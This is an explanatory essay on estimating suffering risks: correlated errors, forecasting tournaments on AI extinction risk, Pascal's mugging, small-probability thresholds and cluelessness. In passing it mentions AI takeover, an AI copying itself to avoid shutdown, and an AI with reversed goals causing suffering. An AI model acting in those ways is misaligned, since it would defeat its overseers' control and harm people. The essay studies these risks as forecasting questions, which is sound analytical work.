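Suppose an estimate multiplies two numbers, and each is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 50% chance that they cancel out, a 25% chance that the result is 100 times too high and a 25% chance that it is 100 times too low. If both errors have the same cause and always go in the same direction, the result is always wrong by a factor of 100.

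More generally, if each number's uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, the spread of the product is:

- √(s₁² + s₂² + … ) if the errors are independent
- s₁ + s₂ + … if they all have the same cause and go in the same direction

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the widths of the individual ranges in powers of ten. With the narrower population range, the four widths in the table are 16, 5.7, 5 and 3.4. The product has a range of about 18 powers of ten if the errors are independent, which is little more than the 16 for population alone, and about 30, or nearly double, if they are completely shared.

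Some errors probably affect both the probability and the scale. Someone who overestimates how easily computers can feel will probably give digital minds too much moral weight and overestimate the probability of a future full of suffering minds. Someone who overestimates how easy it is to settle space will overestimate both the future population and the probability of most routes to astronomical suffering. Other errors offset each other. If a fixed amount of computing power supports ten times as many minds as expected, each may have only a tenth of the expected moral weight.

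#### An example from AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the chance that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, shows how widely results can vary when they come from multiplying probabilities. It uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, such as developers having strong incentives to build the AI and people failing to contain it. In a survey for the essay, 42 people estimated the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

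The essay then runs a simulation that picks one person's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results are below 3%, and about one in 20 is 50% or higher. One very low answer makes the whole product small, however high the other answers are.

The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of its results. This describes a typical result, but it is the wrong probability to act on. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the geometric mean is 2%, but the chance of catastrophe is about 20%. A geometric mean understates expected suffering in the same way.

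Picking each answer separately also assumes that people's answers to different steps are unrelated. The essay describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the estimates for each step. One possible reason is that the same people gave high answers at several steps.

### The people who make the estimates

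The few people who have published estimates often read and comment on each other's work. Anthis thanks Baumann, Brauner, Dickens, DiGiovanni and Knutsson for feedback, and Newberry thanks MacAskill, Ord and Shulman. Newberry's estimate that humanity would last a million years on Earth comes from a book by Ord.

This exchange catches mistakes, as Shulman's criticism of Dickens's model did, but it also makes the estimates less independent. Later writers may start from an existing number and adjust it too little, a bias known as anchoring. Anthis deliberately moves his estimates towards other people's. This is sensible for an individual, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

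People who choose to study a risk are likely to be unusually worried about it. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the 14 self-described experts put the overall risk at 39.1% on average, compared with 23.2% for all respondents. The essay attributes the difference to this selection effect. The effect may be stronger for suffering risks, since someone who thinks such risks are almost impossible has little reason to publish a probability.

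Optimists may have examined the question less. Anthis asked people focused on the long-term future whether human expansion would be good, and he guesses that more than 90% of them had never considered it. He thinks effective altruists are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, because extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about and saving humanity is an appealing goal. But he notes that pessimism is fashionable in some groups.

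Correcting for either bias is hard without taking a moral position. Evolution may have made people care more about suffering than they should, because one mistake could end an animal's chances of reproducing. That would be a reason to discount pessimistic intuitions. Or people may react strongly to suffering because it is worse than happiness is good, which would be a reason to trust those intuitions.

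People's moral views also seem to correlate with their forecasts. Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, was once much more confident that happiness would outweigh suffering than Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but if the correlation is real, it widens disagreements about whether the future will be good.

Suppose an optimist expects 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and uses an exchange rate of 1, while a pessimist expects 10 units and uses a rate of 100. For each unit of suffering, the future is worth 999 to the optimist and −90 to the pessimist. If they kept their forecasts but swapped exchange rates, it would be worth 900 to the optimist and 9 to the pessimist, and both would call the future good.

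### Whether argument narrows the gap

Nobody has run a large forecasting exercise on suffering risks, but there have been several on human extinction and other catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of predicting near-term events accurately. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

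Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Different expectations about the pace of AI progress explained only part of the gap. In a later survey, assuming that AI able to replace human workers would arrive by 2070 raised the experts' median for extinction from 2% to 6% and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

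In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

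The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so they scored long-range forecasts partly by how well people predicted other participants' answers. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another. This may be because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. A similar test on suffering risks might mainly reward people for knowing the few others who work on them.

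#### A longer conversation

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's figure was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to something outside the discussion, the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

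The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. They also looked for questions that could be resolved by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their views, on average.

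The groups also differed in how they reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. This difference would matter even more for suffering risks, because nearly all the evidence about them is theoretical arguments with many steps.

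Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about when things might go wrong. Their estimates came much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including very low human well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

#### What later evidence changed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term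 risk. The results therefore do little to show whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would probably help less with estimates of suffering risks, because the people making these estimates share sources and read each other's drafts.

More recent surveys suggest that events can bring forecasters' estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a separate panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

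In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such an event would be far smaller than an existential catastrophe, so despite this closer agreement, the two groups may still disagree about extinction. The experts' estimates also depended heavily on how fast AI improves. Their median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

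Forecasters can observe how quickly AI improves and how much harm it does, but they are unlikely to observe anything soon that settles whether digital minds suffer or how many there will eventually be. Anthis would like to see a survey of 5 to 30 people who have studied the arguments about the value of the future, in which each person gives a range for every input. Judging by the tournament, the respondents might not change each other's minds, but their answers would show which inputs they disagree about.

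## Tiny probabilities and very large stakes

People who disagree about how likely s-risks are might still agree that reducing them should come first, because so much suffering is at stake. The argument goes like this:

1. One option is better than another if its expected value is higher.
2. Suffering is bad in proportion to its amount, wherever and whenever it happens.
3. An s-risk would contain astronomically more suffering than anyone could prevent in other ways.
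4. Some efforts make an s-risk at least slightly less likely.
5. The amount at stake is so large that even a minute reduction in the risk prevents more expected suffering than any other use of the same effort.

Therefore, reducing s-risks should take priority.

Suppose an s-risk would contain 10^30 human-years of suffering, and a donor could instead prevent 1,000 human-years of equally bad suffering for certain (both figures are invented). The two options have the same expected value if the donor's chance of preventing the s-risk is 10^-27, about the chance of tossing 90 heads in a row. If the chance is any higher, working on the s-risk has the higher expected value.

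### Pascal's mugging

Many people think something has gone wrong if such a small probability can determine what someone should do. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses at length. A stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost sure this is a lie. But if he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that it is true, paying brings him an expected 1,000 happy days. If he thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days. Pascal could refuse on the grounds that the chance is exactly zero, but then no evidence could change his mind.

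In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour brings the story closer to real debates about the future. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes a certain ale is also developing vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The story would be about s-risks if the stranger warned instead of a computer full of suffering minds.

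The same reasoning can favour causing suffering. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a series of bets. Each time Pascal loses, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for the next 50 years. If he ever wins, Satan creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. Pascal's chance of winning even once in a billion years is far below 10^-27, but the prize is large enough to make up for that, so he accepts. Anyone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering, and who always maximises expected value, would have to accept too.

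### The chance of an s-risk and the chance of preventing it

Work on s-risks resembles a mugging only if it depends on a tiny probability. Whether it does depends on which probability is meant. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an s-risk, and that one person's work has a one in a trillion chance of preventing it. There are then three possibilities:

- There is a 99% chance that no s-risk would have happened anyway.
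- There is a chance of just under 1% that an s-risk happens despite the work.
- There is a one in a trillion chance that the work makes the difference.

The work reduces the risk from 1% to 0.9999999999%. With 10^30 human-years of suffering at stake, it prevents an expected 10^18 human-years, a thousand trillion times as much as the donor's safe option, though the work will almost certainly prevent nothing.

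The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that it may make sense to ignore extremely small probabilities, but argues that s-risks are not that improbable. It cites the many routes to astronomical suffering, the long record of mass suffering, new technology and a growing population. These are reasons to think that the 1% is not too small to matter, or that an s-risk would be very large, but not that one person's chance of preventing it is higher than one in a trillion.

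The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure themselves against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them. The 1% chance of an s-risk is 10,000 times higher than one in a million, but the chance of preventing it is a million times lower.

Kosonen estimates a donor's chance of helping to prevent an existential catastrophe, a related problem. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI will cause one in the next 100 years, and that spending $1 billion on safety would reduce this risk by a hundredth. A $10,000 donation is one hundred-thousandth of that sum, so its chance of preventing the catastrophe is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in ten billion. If the same spending reduced a 1% chance of an s-risk by the same proportion, the chance of preventing it would be one in a billion for a $10,000 donation and one in a trillion for a $10 donation.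 There is little evidence on whether money spent on s-risks would be that effective.

These figures must also allow for the chance of making things worse. If someone's work had a two in a trillion chance of preventing an s-risk and a three in a trillion chance of causing one, it would do harm on average. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) uses a similar idea to defend ordinary decision theory. For every mugger who would reward Pascal for paying, there might be others who would reward him for refusing, and these possibilities may cancel out. This is a good reply to a stranger who offers no evidence, but it counts against s-risk research only if the research is about as likely to cause an s-risk as to prevent one.

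### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct answer to the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. The difficulty is deciding where to put the threshold. Kosonen discusses three suggestions:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore it.
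- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would keep nobody awake at night.
- The philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen. He thinks other people may reasonably choose differently.

| Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
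|---|---|---|---|
| An s-risk happens: 1% | counts | counts | counts |
| $10,000 for AI safety prevents a catastrophe: 1 in 10 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |
| One person's work prevents an s-risk: 1 in a trillion | ignored | ignored | counts |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection prevents extinction: 1 in 33,000 trillion | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The 1% and the one in a trillion are the invented figures from the example above, and the other two are estimates by Kosonen. Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would also rule out the precautions people take every day against one-in-a-million risks. Monton's threshold allows these precautions, but it is so low that it does not rule out the argument for working on s-risks.

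#### Dividing one risk into many

Even if people agree on a threshold, the verdict depends on how they group the risks, as it does for the risk of torture on a lexical view. Condorcet would count a 1% chance of an s-risk. But if it could happen in 2,000 equally likely ways, each has a chance of only 1 in 200,000, and someone who considered them one at a time would ignore them all. Kosonen points out that anyone could make every outcome improbable enough to ignore by describing outcomes in enough detail, for example by treating an asteroid strike at one o'clock and another at two o'clock as different outcomes.

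One solution is to rank possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts doesn't change its place in the ranking. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance of an s-risk, this rule drops only the worst hundredth of the s-risk futures. It also counts the one in a trillion reduction in full, because it ignores extreme outcomes, not small changes in the probability of the others. But the futures it drops might contain most of the expected suffering. For example, the rule could entirely leave out an AI with reversed goals if its probability is below the threshold, even if it would cause a million times as much suffering as other s-risks.

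Another version is to ignore unlikely circumstances instead of unlikely outcomes. The person in the example would then disregard the one in a trillion case in which their work makes the difference. This defeats the argument, but it can lead to disaster when many people follow it. If ten billion people each had a one in a trillion chance of preventing the s-risk, and their efforts added up, together they could eliminate the 1% risk. But each of them would do nothing, because they would disregard their own chance as too small.

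Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities should consider what everyone could achieve together. This would also separate real risks from muggings, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anyone would be rewarded would remain tiny however many people paid him. But it is unclear who belongs to the group. If it contains only the people who work explicitly on s-risks, of whom there are fewer than 50, and each has a one in a trillion chance, their combined chance is at most one in 20 billion, which Buffon and Condorcet would still ignore.

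### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have had for free, although each trade seemed good to them. Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities are open to one. As an illustration, suppose that someone ignores every probability below 1%, which is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy:

1. They have a ticket that pays $1,000 if a spinner lands on red, which has a 40% chance.
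2. A trader promises that if it does land on red, they may exchange the $1,000 for a 2% chance of $1 million. They know they would accept, because 2% is above their threshold and the gamble is worth $20,000 on average.
3. Looking ahead, they see that their ticket really gives them a 40% chance of a 2% chance of $1 million, or 0.8% overall. This is below their threshold, so the ticket now seems worthless to them.
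4. The trader offers to replace it with an identical ticket that doesn't allow the later exchange. This has a 40% chance of paying $1,000, so they would pay anything up to $400 for it.

They have now paid for a gamble they already had. They could have kept the first ticket and turned down the exchange.

The trick works because this person violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it should still be better when each is combined with the same chance of something else. They prefer a 2% chance of $1 million to a certain $1,000, but reverse that preference when there is only a 40% chance of getting either option.

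People who ignore tiny probabilities could avoid the trap by deciding in advance to refuse the exchange and sticking to that decision. But Kosonen shows that this policy can be disastrous. Suppose they have a 98% chance of receiving a tiny benefit. In the other 2% of cases, they must choose between getting nothing and a gamble with a 49% chance of a terrible outcome and a 51% chance of the same tiny benefit. Planning to take the gamble adds a 0.98% chance of the terrible outcome, which they ignore, and a 1.02% chance of the benefit, which they count, so they resolve to take it. If they stick to this when the time comes, they will accept a 49% chance of the terrible outcome for a 51% chance of a tiny benefit. This holds however terrible the outcome is, even if it is an s-risk.

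This is a more serious objection than the lost money, because it applies even if no trader ever appears. But it doesn't show that people should follow expected value instead. Kosonen notes that people who follow expected value are also open to money pumps if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Setting a limit would stop the mugger from raising the stakes indefinitely, but once enough lives were at stake, saving a fixed number for certain would be better than almost certainly saving any larger number.

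In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between recklessness and timidity. Under a reckless theory, a large enough payoff can always make up for a tiny probability, which they argue conflicts with some very plausible principles. A timid theory sometimes rejects an enormously larger payoff because its probability is very slightly lower. There may be no comfortable position between the two.

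### When the expected value does not exist

The argument for prioritising s-risks has a further problem if the expected value of the future doesn't exist. Suppose that the possible futures have these values and probabilities:

| Value of the future | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 8/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| −4 | 1/16 | −1/4 |
| and so on | | |

Each future is half as likely as the one before, and the products continue as 1/5, −1/6, 1/7 and so on. Added up in this order, they come to about 0.69. But suppose someone takes one positive term and then two negative ones each time:

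1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Subtracting the first negative number in each group from the positive one before it gives:

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Every term is now half of the corresponding term in the original series, so the total is about 0.35. Only the order has changed; the futures and their probabilities are the same. Other orders can produce any total, positive or negative, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. Possible futures have no natural order, so there is no correct total.

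Decision theorists call this example the Pasadena game. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the real future may have the same problem. In his model, life spreads into separate clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, and life ends only if every cluster dies out. The average value of life is equally likely to be positive or negative.

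He approximates the result with a curve on which futures at least 100 times as good are only a tenth as likely. Each hundredfold increase in value therefore adds ten times as much to the expected value as the one before. The contributions from good futures add up to infinity and those from bad futures to minus infinity, although every individual future has a finite value. Someone who counts only suffering doesn't have to subtract one infinity from the other, but their expected total is infinite whatever they do, so they still cannot compare their options.

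Wilkinson doesn't need the model to be likely. Mixing it with other models leaves the expected value undefined as long as it has any chance of being right. He answers three objections in this way:

- **Growth may have to stop.** This may well be true, but nobody knows it for certain.
- **One disaster might destroy every cluster.** There is some chance that such disasters are physically impossible.
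- **Good futures may be more likely than bad ones.** This makes the curve lopsided, but both sides still add up to infinity.

Anyone who is entirely certain that the future has a maximum size can reject the conclusion, but few people could justify such certainty. A separate paper, Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argues that the mere possibility of an infinite future also makes expected totals infinite or undefined.

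If no option has an expected value, expected value theory gives no basis for preventing an s-risk, or even for judging two options with exactly the same consequences equally good.

#### Wilkinson's solution

Giving extreme outcomes less weight would make the totals finite, but Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory. He ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at each point in the ranking, from worst with worst to best with best. He leaves out an equal share of probability at each end, adds up the differences, and checks what happens to the total as the excluded share shrinks towards zero. If making bad futures less likely and good ones more likely improves the outcome at every point, it counts as an improvement under this method, as most people would expect.

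The method also implies that, if suffering and happiness count equally, preventing extinction is good when good futures are more likely than bad ones. For someone who thinks suffering matters 100 times as much as happiness, good futures would have to be more than ten times as likely as bad ones, because on this curve making bad outcomes 100 times worse has the same effect on the extremes as making them ten times more likely.

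One objection is that adding up from the middle at equal speed in both directions is arbitrary, since a different order would give different answers. Wilkinson replies that only this order gives the intuitive result for symmetrical cases, in which every good outcome has an equally likely and equally bad counterpart. This defence is reasonable, but few people think the real future is symmetrical. Another objection is that the method violates Independence, the principle behind the money pump. He answers that any theory that keeps Independence in these cases must violate another very plausible principle. He also acknowledges that his method might fail for more complicated models of the future.

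The method also doesn't help anyone worried about Pascal's mugging. On Wilkinson's model, even the slightest increase in the chance that the future will be good rather than bad is worth more than any finite benefit in the present. A one in 10^100 chance of preventing an s-risk would outweigh saving everyone alive today.

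## Deciding when the probabilities are vague

Expected value theory, even as Wilkinson extends it, needs a definite probability for every outcome. The evidence on s-risks may not support one. Two careful people could read the same arguments and estimate the chance of astronomical suffering at 0.1% and 10% respectively, without either making an obvious mistake.

Vagueness matters most when a project might do harm. Suppose a donor could fund research on how AIs might threaten one another. The research has a 4 in a billion chance of preventing an s-risk that would contain 10^30 human-years of suffering. But publishing it could also help someone make such threats. The chance that this causes an equally large s-risk could plausibly be anything from 1 to 6 in a billion.

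### Using a best guess

The donor could pick the number that seems most reasonable. If that is 3 in a billion, the research lowers the risk by 1 in a billion and prevents an expected 10^21 human-years of suffering, so it is worth funding. Being unsure of the number doesn't change the decision. A donor who gives equal credence to 1, 2 and 6 in a billion can average them, which again gives 3 in a billion.

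*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists several defences of this approach. People have to choose something, and precise numbers may lead to better decisions in practice. Human intuitions about what does the most good may also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to favour one option.

The main objection is that the guess is arbitrary. Another donor with the same evidence might say 5 in a billion, and the research would then add an expected 10^21 human-years of suffering. Replying to the defences, DiGiovanni argues that having to choose is not a reason to choose one option over the other, and that there is no direct evidence that intuitions about the whole future track the truth. Forecasters have a good record on some near-term questions, but it is unclear how much can be inferred from it about forecasts of civilisations in space.

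### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

Another response is to discount an estimate more heavily the less certain it is. This requires a prior, a view of how much good projects of the same kind usually do. The final figure lies between the prior and the raw estimate. If the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, then:

log(final estimate) = w × log(raw estimate) + (1 − w) × log(prior median)

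w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

- σ is the spread of the prior, in powers of ten.
- s is the likely error in the raw estimate, also in powers of ten.

Suppose the median project does 1 unit of good. Project A has a raw estimate of 10,000 units and a likely error of one power of ten. Project B has a raw estimate of a million units but a likely error of two powers of ten.

| Spread of the prior | Project A after shrinking | Project B after shrinking |
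|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 14,000 |

By median, B looks 100 times better than A at first, but falls behind unless the prior is very wide. If the donor compares averages instead, B overtakes A at a spread of about 1.4.

Dickens's model gave a similar result. According to *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, the raw estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times higher than that for animal advocacy, but much less certain. After shrinkage, AI safety research was estimated to be 10,000 times as good as the direct effects of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and animal advocacy 20,000 times as good.

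#### How much the prior matters

These totals depend heavily on the prior, but the ranking is more stable. Dickens had assumed that the median project aimed at the far future did 100 times as much good as GiveDirectly's direct effects, and that the median animal project did 10 times as much. Setting both multipliers to 1 cut the results more than 80-fold, to 119 for AI safety and 240 for animal advocacy, but animal advocacy still came out about twice as good.

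Changing the spread of the prior can reverse the ranking of projects. Dickens used a spread of 0.5 powers of ten for most of the tests, and AI safety moved ahead only when the spread reached 3. At that width, about one project in six would be at least 1,000 times as good as the median, which Dickens considered far too optimistic. The shape of the prior also matters. Dickens's second choice, a Pareto distribution, allows more extreme successes and rates projects with high but uncertain estimates much more favorably.

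Other changes to the model had similar effects. AI safety came out ahead if the error in the estimate of the work needed to prevent a catastrophe fell from 1.7 to about 1. AI safety was also about three times as good as animal advocacy if advocacy did not make hedonium more likely.

Shrinking the estimates also doesn't reveal ordinary mistakes. In the model, persuading AI researchers to care about animals at first came out ahead by a factor of five or more. Dickens then found an arithmetic error that had made the raw estimate wrong by several powers of ten, and correcting it put the option slightly behind AI safety.

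The biggest problem for s-risks is finding a prior. Nobody has measured the results of any project to prevent an s-risk, so it is unclear which other projects to compare such a project with. The curve that Dickens used also contains only positive numbers, so shrinking an estimate can make a huge benefit small but can't turn it into a harm. Dickens therefore had to combine good and bad effects before shrinking the result. This means the donor can't use shrinking to determine whether the threat research does more good than harm.

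### Using a range of probabilities

Instead of choosing one number, the donor could keep the whole range, which is called an imprecise credence. Under a common rule for such cases, the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range.

| Chance that the side effect causes an s-risk | Overall effect on the chance of an s-risk | Expected human-years of suffering prevented |
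|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | falls by 3 in a billion | 3 × 10^21 |
| 3 in a billion | falls by 1 in a billion | 10^21 |
| 4 in a billion | no change | 0 |
| 6 in a billion | rises by 2 in a billion | −2 × 10^21 |

At the top of the table, funding the research is better than doing nothing, and at the bottom it is worse, so by this rule it is neither better nor worse overall. The two options are not equally good either. If they were, adding any small benefit to one would make it the better option. But if the research were also certain to prevent 1,000 human-years of suffering, the range would still run from about −2 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21, so funding it would still be neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

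#### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it in 2016. In the first, the possibilities cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might change whom they meet and so lead, generations later, to the birth of a tyrant, but it might just as easily prevent one. In the second, which Greaves thought harder, there are real but conflicting reasons to expect good or bad effects. For example, saving children's lives may affect population growth in ways that could be good or bad.

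Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies the maximality rule to such cases. If long-run effects matter most and nobody can weigh them, a donor may be unable to say that preventing malaria is better than granting wishes to sick children.

In a series of posts in 2025, DiGiovanni extended the argument to outcomes that nobody has thought of. People can't list every way the future might go, and they understand many of the possibilities they can list only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, therefore replaces the usual expected value with a range that covers every plausible way of filling in the gaps. The 2026 summary sets out the argument in three steps:

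1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that an ideal version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

Therefore, nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

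Part of the evidence for the third step is that past discoveries have made good ideas look bad. The literature on s-risks has several such reversals. Giving an AI concern for suffering looks obviously good, but if its goals were accidentally reversed, it could try to cause suffering instead. Settling space seems likely to increase suffering, though it might reduce it if crueller aliens would otherwise settle the same region.

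#### Replies

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown consequences are good or bad is not evidence that they cancel out perfectly. Discovering one new consequence should also change what people expect of those still undiscovered, which would upset any balance there was.

Another reply is that people often face unforeseen outcomes and still make sensible decisions. DiGiovanni accepts this for ordinary life, where people understand how things work and have often succeeded before, but thinks they have neither that understanding nor that record of success for the whole future. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be very hard without being hopeless, and that it is far too early to conclude that no investigation could help. This is a strong objection to the third step because that step makes a claim about every pair of actions. *The Train to Arbitraryland*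 suggests testing that claim by starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then adding realistic complications one at a time to see where the preference for not pressing it stops being justified.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the practical response that people may as well act as though the argument is wrong, because if it is right, there is no impartial reason to do anything in particular. DiGiovanni replies that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, and that these might favor acting differently.

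In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, and it drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay on combining actions. In the donor's case, suppose a rival project persuades researchers to keep studies of threats private. It raises the risk by 2 in a billion if the side effect has a 1 in a billion chance, and lowers it by 3 in a billion if that chance is 6 in a billion. Tossing a coin to choose between the two projects lowers the risk by an average of 0.5 in a billion at both ends of the range, and at every point between them if the effect changes steadily. Doing nothing is therefore worse than tossing the coin, even though neither project on its own is better than doing nothing.

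Thornley also suggests choosing an action that is best under at least one probability in the range. One of the judges called this very thin support, because the same action might look terrible under the other probabilities.

Vinding shared second prize for proposing degrees of preference. One possible formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The threat research ranges from −2 to 3, so its midpoint is 0.5 and its half-width is 2.5, while doing nothing scores exactly 0. This gives 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, a weak preference for the research. But if the chance of the side effect could be as high as 8 in a billion, the range would run from −4 to 3 and the result would be −0.14, a weak preference for doing nothing. The result therefore depends on where the range ends, and a judge similarly complained that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly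 fuzzy.

The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, whose own argument was being challenged. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change their minds, and that they did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000.

### Modelling how influence fades

We need not be completely clueless about the future if we can estimate how quickly our influence on it weakens. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risks would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, on a deliberately low estimate.

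The model's main parameter is r, the expected number of events per year that wipe out the difference the research made. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new civilisation could replace the one it failed to save. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), so:

expected benefit = 2 × 10^-14 × sum over all future years of (value in that year × e^(−rt))

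With space settlement, growth is roughly cubic, as in one of Muñoz Morán's cases. The total then grows in proportion to 1/r⁴ over much of the range, so dividing r by ten can make the research 10,000 times as valuable. In the table, public health has a value of 1.

| Events per year (r) | Influence left after 100,000 years | Value of the research with space settlement | Value of the research on Earth only |
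|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost none | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 37% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 90% | 47 million | 0.01 |

The research is better than public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or one event every 83 million years.

Uncertainty about these numbers strengthens the case for the research. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a 0.1% chance that r is one in a million or less. On Tarsney's other assumptions, the research is still at least 47 times as good as public health. But nearly all of that value comes from very unlikely futures, which brings back the problem of tiny probabilities.

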